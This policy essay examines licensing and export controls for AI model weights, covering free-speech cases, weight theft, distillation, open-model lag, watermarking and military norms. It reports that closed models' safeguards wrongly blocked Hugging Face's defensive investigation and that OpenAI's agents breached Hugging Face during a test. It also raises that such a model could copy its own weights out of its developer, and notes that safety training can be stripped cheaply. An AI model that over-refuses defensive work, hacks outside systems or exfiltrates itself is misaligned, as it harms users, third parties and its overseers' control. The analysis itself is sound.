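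Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued over the licence requirement for posting encryption programs online, which he wanted to do for his course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court added that the government may regulate what code makes computers do if it shows a real harm and restricts no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licence requirement passed that test. The ruling still stands, and it gives developers an argument against licensing while leaving room for a narrow control backed by evidence.

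In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether they were munitions data. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to lift the restriction while the case continued, holding that the public interest in national security outweighed the company's interest. The court did not decide whether the files were speech.

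The federal government settled in 2018. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general then ordered the company to stop, and the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. The law applies within the state, where export controls have no effect.

On 12 February 2026, a unanimous Third Circuit panel ruled against the company in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Ann Krause wrote that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" has no First Amendment protection, as quoted in Colion Noir's gun-rights commentary *Third Circuit*. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) notes that the panel accepted that code can be speech but found that the company had presented too few facts to show that its code was expressive.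 A later plaintiff with stronger evidence of expressive use could win.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is protected "without more" or only when it shows further signs of expressiveness. It argues that the appeals courts now disagree on this question. As of August 2026, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

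### Are weights more like an essay or a gun file?

People write source code partly so that other people can read it, but nobody learns an idea by reading 200 gigabytes of weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, relies on this difference to argue that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Under the Third Circuit's test, a company that released Model E simply as a product would probably lose a First Amendment claim.

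Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view. It describes language models as models of expressive activity, which gives them a claim to count as pure speech and receive the strongest constitutional protection. The essay concedes that this is contestable. One difficulty is that a control on Model E would target its ability to break into computers, which has little to do with any message its developer wanted to convey.

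The better argument for protection comes from research. Scientists examine published weights to learn how models work, and they publish altered versions so that others can check the results. A university that released weights for this purpose could show the expressive use that Defense Distributed failed to show. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the government could still regulate what the weights do.

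Research papers have much clearer protection. If the US government copied China's draft and required licences for training methods as well as weights, it would be licensing ordinary scientific writing. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. For the same reason, a judge asked to block the release of Model E would want to know what it could do that models already available for download could not.

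### A licence with speech safeguards

In his October 2026 article, Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections from the start, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Such a system would survive a later court ruling that they are.

Courts have worked out what such protections involve, largely in cases about film censorship. Officials need clear published criteria, so that they cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. They must decide quickly, and if they refuse, the government must go to court to justify the refusal and a judge must review it promptly.

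Existing export controls would fail most of these tests. The clearest example is Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, which set a 90-minute deadline and included no technical findings. Under the ordinary procedure, an exporter must apply and wait up to 90 days for agencies to decide the application or refer it to the president. The statute also shields decisions from the usual form of court review, though a developer could still bring a constitutional claim.

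A compliant system might require a developer to give government testers access to any model above some threshold before publishing it. The testers would have 30 days to object, and if they did not, the developer could publish. To block the release, the government would have to show a judge that the model has a specific dangerous ability and that no downloadable model matches it. The judge could hear classified evidence in private.

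The deadline is the weak point. The film cases rest on the assumption that the public should see a film if officials are slow to review it, and that an unsuitable film does only modest harm. Weights released on day 31 cannot be recalled, even if testers find on day 40 that the model can help design a virus. A longer deadline would reduce that risk but make the licence harder to defend in court.

Broad discretion also creates a risk that officials will use export controls for political ends. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato, a libertarian think tank, worries that an administration could use such powers against a developer whose models it considers "too woke".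 Published criteria and judicial review would make such abuse much harder.

### From the 2024 advice to the current dispute

The US government's main study of the subject is a 2024 report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that had asked for public comments that February. Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), written for CNAS, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might make open models lag further behind closed ones. NTIA's report advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence, set out in advance what would justify restrictions, and be ready to act.

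The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 superseded that advice by promoting open models rather than just tolerating them, on the ground that they have "geostrategic value", as quoted by Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. By August 2026, they reported, officials were considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models but had not agreed on any. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025, according to CNAS, and found that one from DeepSeek complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. But the Center runs these tests after the weights are published, and no rule specifies what result would lead to a restriction.

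Limits on Chinese models would also raise the speech question, because they would restrict what Americans can receive. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist mail before the Post Office would deliver it. If weights are speech, a ban on downloading them from China would face the same objection.

Talk of restrictions prompted an open letter in July, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and is also used by the US military. More than 70 companies signed, including Google and Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban, arguing that defenders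 need models as capable as the attackers'.

CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Fable. Their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. The signatories also have money at stake, since Microsoft rents out servers that run open models and Nvidia sells the chips.

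In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It claims that these models benefit companies across many industries, partly by lowering costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open models at home would favour closed developers and leave other countries to lead in open ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues from liberty that an open model is the only kind of AI a user can truly own.

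Licensing would be a particular problem for open models because a licence normally depends on the recipient. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. It prefers to judge each model separately. A licence that approved or refused a release to everyone, as in the 30-day scheme above, would avoid customer checks and also cover domestic misuse, but it would be very different from export control.

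Few people on the other side want a ban. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. He thinks biology is the worst case, because a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defences would take years. Critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging open models to protect its business. Whatever his motives, his argument about viruses depends on how much such a model would add to an attacker's skill, which remains disputed.

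*Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes several levels of release, with limits on how open each model may be based on a risk assessment. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but sees no reason to exempt such models from duties to reduce risk.

The closest proposal in Congress to a licensing requirement is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the bill in detail, writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that its full licensing scheme would apply only to developers with very large revenue and spending on AI, and that the bill would also create an emergency power to shut models down. He also argues that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and promise that anyone may publish any model. He is right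 if a published model can pose such a risk, but the promise could still be worth making if the risk is small or if foreign developers would publish an equivalent model anyway.

Instead of requiring licences, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would offer an antitrust exemption to American laboratories that commit to releasing open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The laboratories want the exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. A company could decline the deal, so the speech problem would be smaller than with a licence. The institute admits that it may be hard to find models good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish.

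All these American schemes would have limited practical effect, because the US companies with the strongest models mostly keep their best weights private, and the leading open developers are in China, where US licensing rules would not stop them from publishing. Beijing could stop them, and CNAS (2026) reports that the limits China's commerce ministry discussed with developers in July went as far as barring public release. CNAS's October commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes the draft export controls as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open models. If that happens, governments and companies that planned to run downloaded Chinese models on their own hardware would keep the versions they already have but might get no new ones.

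## How controlled weights can still spread

A developer that keeps its weights closed and sells no copies abroad can still lose its lead. Someone can steal the weights, a competitor can train a model on answers it gets through a paid account, or a competitor can build an equally capable model on its own. Export licensing does little to prevent this, because nobody involved applies for a licence.

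### Copying a frontier model

Take a model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The file is 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A fast commercial internet line carries 10 gigabits, or 10^10 bits, per second:

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Forkast (2026). At one byte each, they would take about 37 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

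A stolen centrifuge enriches very little uranium, and a weapons programme needs thousands of centrifuges running for months. Someone who steals a weights file has the finished model and can make a thousand more copies by the next day. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original file is still there.

A limit on outgoing traffic, like the one the January 2025 rule set for data centres abroad, makes model weights very slow to leak over a network because the files are so large, but it does not stop an employee from carrying them out on a portable drive.

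### Theft

A thief who copies the weights once, and has the software and hardware to run them, gets the whole model without paying for the training run. Many safeguards on commercial models, such as the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5, check requests and answers as they pass through the service, so a thief who takes only the weights can run the model without those checks.

In a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. The report describes 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

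| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, and employees who turn against the company |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of those states |

A control meant to keep weights from a foreign army needs SL4 or SL5 security, because the army's government can use its intelligence service to steal them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker noted that no company has confirmed this. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force that is trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies can adopt, while the companies' security teams try not to slow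 development.

Anthropic tightened its protection of weights in May 2025, partly by limiting outgoing network traffic, but it did not claim to be safe from a state that specifically targeted it. Insiders are also a proven risk. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding took information about the infrastructure used to build models, not a model itself, but someone with similar access to weights could have copied them.

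AI systems can now do some of the hacking themselves. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* calls the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models the first reported case of frontier models breaching an outside company during a developer's internal test. A model with that skill could look for another company's weights or copy its own out of its developer's systems.

Public reports are a poor guide to how often weights are stolen, because a company might not know it had lost a copy and would have commercial reasons to keep quiet if it did. A licence requirement adds criminal penalties, which may deter an employee or a careless business partner. These penalties do not deter a foreign intelligence service, so preventing theft depends mostly on the developer's own security.

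### Distillation through paid access

A developer that wants to distil a competitor's model needs accounts with the provider, a reasonably good model of its own to start from, and chips for training.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The review found that distilling American models has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with Beijing's encouragement. But Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It mostly preserves selected skills in smaller models that cost less to run.

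The scale of the reported campaigns supports that. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's main model family, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might generate. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the 30 trillion assumed earlier for training a large Chinese model. A collection of that size can improve a capable model's coding or reasoning, but the developer still has to build that model first.

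In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency accused six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself but objects to fake accounts and breaches of its terms of service.

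Later accusations are harder to assess because nobody has published the server logs or training data that would settle them. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* recounts press reports, based on anonymous sources, that two Chinese developers had relied heavily on OpenAI's flagship model. Similar answers from two models do not prove that one learned from the other, and Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The Reuters documents are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but they don't show how much it contributed to any particular frontier model.

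Providers can slow distillation by closing accounts, hiding the model's reasoning steps and detecting suspicious patterns of questions. Anthropic estimated from early evidence that its new defences had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Sources quoted by IBTimes UK said the distillers then turned to OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Stronger defences at one provider may therefore only shift distillation to another.

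A control that covers weights but not API access does not restrict distillation, but the US government has threatened sanctions. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that adding offenders to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, would be "on the table".

Distillation may be least useful for copying the abilities that worry armies most. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing attack code. This is plausible because a provider's filters block many of the answers that would teach a student model to attack, but Chinese developers may instead have spent less effort on hacking.

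### Rivals that train their own models

A rival that trains its own model needs chips, data, engineers and several months. It then has full control of a model that no American rule on weights covers. The shortage of chips slows it most, although some developers have made up for the shortage with greater efficiency.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the American threshold, though it labels this figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general ability, a difference well within the margin of error. A rival therefore appears to have matched a model large enough to be controlled within seven months, using about a hundredth of the computing power.

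The same group measured the general lag in May 2026, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gaps averaged four months. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated re-estimates of the scores. When the group required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

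A third calculation gives an even longer lag of about seven months. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year. Closing the gap at that speed would take 8 ÷ 14 of a year.

All of these estimates may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them to the public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It concedes that testers who run Chinese models through outside hosting companies may get degraded versions, which would exaggerate the gap.

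Hacking ability needs to be measured separately, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. It then compared their release dates with those of closed models that had similar success rates. GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five.

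The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was released, so the institute's summary figure of four to seven months somewhat understates DeepSeek's lag. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

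The gap may not stay narrow, because two American models made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. In July, CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, and AISI tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network. The model reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so with an average of 20.

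Results also depend on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed them at writing code to exploit flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on a broader measure of cyber skills in October.

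The newest general figure is lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so the figure depends heavily on the date of measurement. The best American open model, from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

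| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

### The time a perfect control would buy

Suppose a government could stop every unlicensed transfer of a closed model's weights, including theft. Call L the number of months until a model of equal ability is available from somewhere else, and D the number of months until the weights would have got out without the control. The control then buys

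L − D months, or nothing if D is larger than L.

If a foreign customer would have bought a copy one month after release and L is six months, the control delays access by five months. If the developer would have kept its weights secret for a year anyway, the control adds no delay. Most developers of closed frontier models guard their weights, so the control gains time mainly where the weights would otherwise have been stolen or sold.

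The measured lags put the ceiling at roughly three to seven months, with the upper half of that range more likely for hacking. The ceiling could be higher because developers often finish a model well before they release it, and the lag figures count only from release. Chinese developers may also be slowing down. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could stretch to nine months. It cites stronger defences against distillation and a report that the developer of the GLM models had delayed releases for lack of advanced chips, after Washington tightened its control on remote computing. Nine months is a journalist's projection rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is sound.

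Efficient training methods, smuggled chips and successful distillation all shorten the time. So does a single theft, which brings it to an end.

The figures also fit some recipients better than others. A criminal group or a small state usually has to wait until somebody publishes a strong model, but the Chinese army might get an unpublished one from a Chinese company. If Beijing restricted publication, open models would fall further behind while the army's access stayed the same. In spring 2026 there was little sign that closed Chinese models were ahead of open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored about 150 on Epoch AI's index and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 about 152, though models that companies never release would not appear there.

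### How much hardware a copy needs

Some people doubt that the spread of weights matters much, because a model is useless without chips to run it. Just holding the 2-terabyte model's weights would take 25 Nvidia H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 14 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips. The Ascend is also slower than Nvidia's new Rubin chip, which according to Tom's Hardware has 25 times its peak speed for running models and about five times its memory bandwidth. On this view, governments should control chips and worry less about weights.

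The argument is good for uses that need a model to do an enormous amount of work, such as reading every message a population sends, but it is much weaker for hacking. One attempt on the simulated company network used up to 100 million tokens, and AISI put the price at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an attempt cost ten times the higher price and one in ten succeeded, each success would cost less than $5,000. Real networks have defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacked, so the true cost is higher, but it would still be small for a state. A military hacking unit with a few racks of servers could get much of the value of a stolen model, and it could hardly be kept from acquiring so few chips.

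### Why a few months can matter to a defender

The UK institute describes the lag as preparation time. While only the closed model has a given ability, defenders with access to it have a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equivalent model without safeguards.

Programmers often publish a program's repaired code before the update reaches its users, and anyone who reads the repair can work out what was wrong. In an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. An organisation that takes a month to install updates was always exposed during that month, but attackers used to need a skilled person to take advantage of it.

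Armed forces run a great deal of commercial software, and a five-month lead is long enough to search it for flaws and install the fixes. That lead is much less useful for a ship's control system that technicians can update only when the ship is in dock. But defenders get a similar lead with every new model, as long as the control on weights holds and the lag stays the same.

That head start helps only people who can use the closed model. ORF Middle East points out that American companies limit their most capable cyber models to a few hundred approved organisations, and cannot predict whom attackers will target next. It argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in the near term for most states and companies. Attackers are already using freely available tools. Researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents were used in an automated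 attack on Taiwan's government in August, according to Axios. A government that restricts weights to buy time for its allies' defences would also have to give those allies access to the model.

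## Whether weight controls can build military norms

A control on weights that causes only a few months' delay might still be worth having if it changed what governments expect of one another. Controls on weapons supply have sometimes done this. A few changed the behaviour of countries outside the supplier group, and occasionally the suppliers later accepted rules for themselves.

### What missile controls achieved

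The closest precedent is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries founded in 1987 and which now has 35 members. It is as informal as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members began by agreeing to define Category I as any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, because 500 kilograms is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Members have a strong presumption against selling these systems and do not sell the factories that make them. Category I includes rockets for launching satellites, so a buyer cannot avoid the controls by calling a missile a space launcher.

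When an item could help deliver weapons of mass destruction, members also ask the buyer's government to promise to use it only for the stated purpose, not to modify or copy it without the supplier's consent, and not to pass on the item or any copy. A licence for weights would need almost the same promises. Members also tell each other about refusals and consult before approving a sale that another member has refused, whereas Wassenaar rules let a member approve the sale and tell the others afterwards.

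These habits affected countries outside the regime. In the 1980s Argentina was developing the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres, with Egypt and Iraq. Members of the regime restricted exports of the parts it needed, and the United States pressed Argentina to stop. Argentina cancelled the project in 1991 and joined the regime two years later. Its new civilian government also wanted better relations with Washington, so the regime was only part of the reason. China never became a member, but in 1992 it promised to follow the guidelines after the United States had sanctioned Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan. It published a similar control list in 2002, although Washington kept accusing Chinese companies of breaking the promise.

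The Missile Technology Control Regime puts no limits on its members' own missiles. But talks among the members led to the Hague Code of Conduct, which opened to all countries in 2002. Governments that join promise to show restraint in developing ballistic missiles and to announce launches in advance. Ninety-three joined at the start, and more than 140 belong now, though China, Iran and North Korea have stayed out. The code is good evidence that a supply regime can lead to rules for the suppliers themselves. However, it came 15 years after the regime began, and it does not cover how armies use missiles in war.

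### Armed drones

The same regime did much worse with armed drones. The American Reaper is large enough to fall into Category I, so Washington refused most requests for it, and until 2015 only Britain had bought armed drones from the United States. China sold armed drones to Iraq, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others. Turkey has been a member since 1997, but its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I limit, and more than 30 countries have bought it. Buyers have used it in Libya, Ethiopia and the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. In July 2020 the United States stopped applying the presumption of denial to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour, largely because its companies were losing sales.

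Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime had chosen the 500-kilogram payload threshold to stop the spread of nuclear missiles. Drone buyers mostly wanted a slow aircraft with a good camera and a few small guided bombs, which needs a far smaller payload.

In October 2016 the United States also tried to get governments to agree on how to use armed drones. More than 50 governments eventually signed a short declaration that the law of war applies to armed drones and that exporters should sell them responsibly. China, Israel and Russia did not sign, and the sponsors never published the more detailed standards they had planned. By then the main exporters that had not signed already had many customers.

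Argentina could not finish the Condor II without imported parts, and the regime's members made most of them. Drone buyers had suppliers outside the regime. Frontier weights are more like drones, because China makes strong models and its companies publish many of them. Few companies can make advanced chips, so chips are more like the missile parts.

### What a weights licence could demand

If the United States licensed weights again, it could let the Seattle company sell a copy of Model E to a friendly country's defence ministry under four conditions. Those conditions would be much easier to check if the ministry used the model on the company's servers instead.

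| Condition on the ministry | If the company runs the model | Once the ministry holds the file |
|---|---|---|
| No use for choosing targets | The company can search its logs | Only the ministry sees the requests |
| No transfer to third parties | There is no file to transfer | A hidden mark can identify the source of a copy that turns up |
| No removal of safeguards | The company controls fine-tuning | An inspector can check one copy but cannot rule out others |
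| Duty to report thefts, serious failures and new uses | The company can compare reports with its logs | The company depends on the ministry's honesty |

The ban on choosing targets is the hardest to check because the ministry would run Model E on computers with no internet connection, and a strike order looks the same whether an officer or a model drafted it. Evidence might come from a defector, an intercepted message or captured equipment. Investigators have traced parts in captured drones back to their makers, and they could similarly identify a model file. But a model as large as Model E would be in a data centre at home, so a captured drone would not contain it.

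Transfers are easier to trace if the developer marks each buyer's copy. Researchers have embedded hidden marks in neural networks since 2017. In a simple version, the company draws a secret random string s of +1s and −1s for each buyer, one for every weight. Where the original weights are θ, the buyer receives θ + εs, with ε too small to affect the model's answers. If a stray copy θ′ turns up, the company calculates, for each buyer,

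score = the average over all weights of (θ′ − θ) × s.

The score is close to ε for the buyer whose copy leaked and close to zero for everyone else. Suppose the person who leaked it tried to hide the mark by changing every weight at random, typically by 100ε. For a model with 10^12 weights, the chance error in the score is about

100ε ÷ √(10^12) = 0.0001ε,

so the mark is still 10,000 times larger than the noise. A thief could remove it by distilling the copy into a new model, at some cost in quality. The larger problem is that the company can only test copies it finds, and a third country's army would have no reason to show anyone its copy.

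Safeguards are cheap to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200. An inspector could check the ministry's file against the approved version by comparing their hashes, short codes that change if even one weight changes. A match would show that the ministry has kept the approved file, but the ministry could still have an altered copy on another machine. It would probably also be allowed to fine-tune the model for its own work, which would change the hash for legitimate reasons.

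A duty to report thefts works best when hiding one has consequences. A bank that hides a theft risks prosecution and damage to its reputation, but no American court will try a foreign defence ministry. The supplier can still refuse to sell the ministry its next model. That penalty matters because a frontier model falls behind within months, but it is weaker if the ministry can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good.

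Governments find such conditions hard to check even for physical weapons. American inspectors are supposed to count certain missiles and night-vision devices abroad every year by serial number. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the counts were overdue for more than $1 billion of such equipment in Ukraine, 59% of the total. Ukraine was at war, but it was generally willing to cooperate. Inspectors could not check model weights this way, because there is no stock of them to count.

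The developer could also send the weights encrypted, so that they run only on chips that check for a valid licence before decrypting them. The developer could then block changes to the model or refuse to renew the licence. However, the buyer would have the machines in its own building and could take its time attacking them. In October 2025, researchers extracted secrets from the protected areas of modern server chips with equipment that cost under $1,000. These protections would probably prevent a company from bypassing the developer's controls, but only delay a state.

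Conditions that nobody can verify can still support a norm. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war without providing for inspections, and governments still cite it, which they can do because its text is public. Export licences are different. US law keeps them largely confidential, and China's commerce ministry does not publish its decisions on individual exports. If a condition against automated targeting exists only in a private letter between the Commerce Department and a company, other governments cannot learn from it or accuse anyone of breaking it. To influence norms, suppliers would have to publish the uses they refuse to support, preferably in wording they all share.

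### The exporter's own army and other objections

Export licences do not restrict the exporting country's own forces. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pentagon head Pete Hegseth used a September speech to announce plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the US military's use of AI and drones. The Commerce Department could refuse every application to export weights without affecting that command. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human accountability when US forces use AI. They would do more to limit the command, but Congress has not passed them.

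The best evidence that export controls can help build military norms comes from landmines. In 1992 the US Congress stopped exports of anti-personnel mines for a year, and later extended the ban. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called on all states to stop exporting them, and dozens did. In 1997 many of the same governments agreed on a treaty that bans using, making and stockpiling the mines as well as selling them, though the United States never joined it. The export ban helped because it implied that the weapon was unacceptable in anyone's hands, and campaigners could ask why an army should use something its government would not sell.

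Weight controls seem less likely than the mine ban to build a norm. Congress banned mine sales to every country, including allies, whereas the January 2025 rule let companies in 18 favoured destinations receive weights without a licence. Such an exemption suggests that the danger depends on who holds the weights. Mines also have a single purpose, unlike weights, and the harm they do is easier for a campaign to explain.

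A licence settles who may hold a model but usually leaves open how they may use it. The June directive relied on a military-intelligence provision without setting any rule for military use. But a transfer rule can take conduct into account. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its members to refuse a sale if there is an overriding risk that the buyer will use the weapons for serious violations of the law of war. Governments could apply the same test to weights, but it would be harder because officials can look at how an army has used its artillery, while few armies have a public record of using frontier models. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia never signed it and the United States never ratified it.

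States outside the group will tend to see it as a cartel. In November 2026 a UN General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian technology site CNews. The resolution calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes a monopoly over AI by a few companies and states. Most of the votes against it came from Western governments. It expressly excludes military uses, so the vote is better evidence of attitudes to access than of attitudes to military AI. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, had accused some major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. China published its own draft controls on weights in October.

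Supplier groups have faced this complaint before. In 1992 the United States sanctioned India's space agency for buying rocket engine technology from Russia, and Indians long resented the Missile Technology Control Regime as a club for countries that already had missiles. Indian engineers built their own engine of the same type, which first flew successfully in 2014, and India joined the regime in 2016. Resentment can fade, but by the time India's did, it had the technology and was joining as a supplier.

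A bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might help sooner. Under the treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. States without frontier developers could similarly accept controls on weights in return for guaranteed access to the models through an API. They would first want to know whether another letter like Lutnick's could override the guarantee.

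The objection about small models is the most damaging one. Consider ResNet-50, a network from 2015 that recognises objects in photographs. It needs about 8 × 10^9 operations to process one image, and training takes roughly three times as many per image. The standard training run goes through 1.28 million images 90 times:

3 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 2.8 × 10^18 operations.

That is about one 36-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. A drone that picks out vehicles under camouflage needs a better network, but a network trained with 10,000 times as much compute would still be thousands of times below the threshold. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that Pakistan's delegation said at the UN in October that armies already use AI to identify targets. A weights control at 10^26 would not cover most of those systems.

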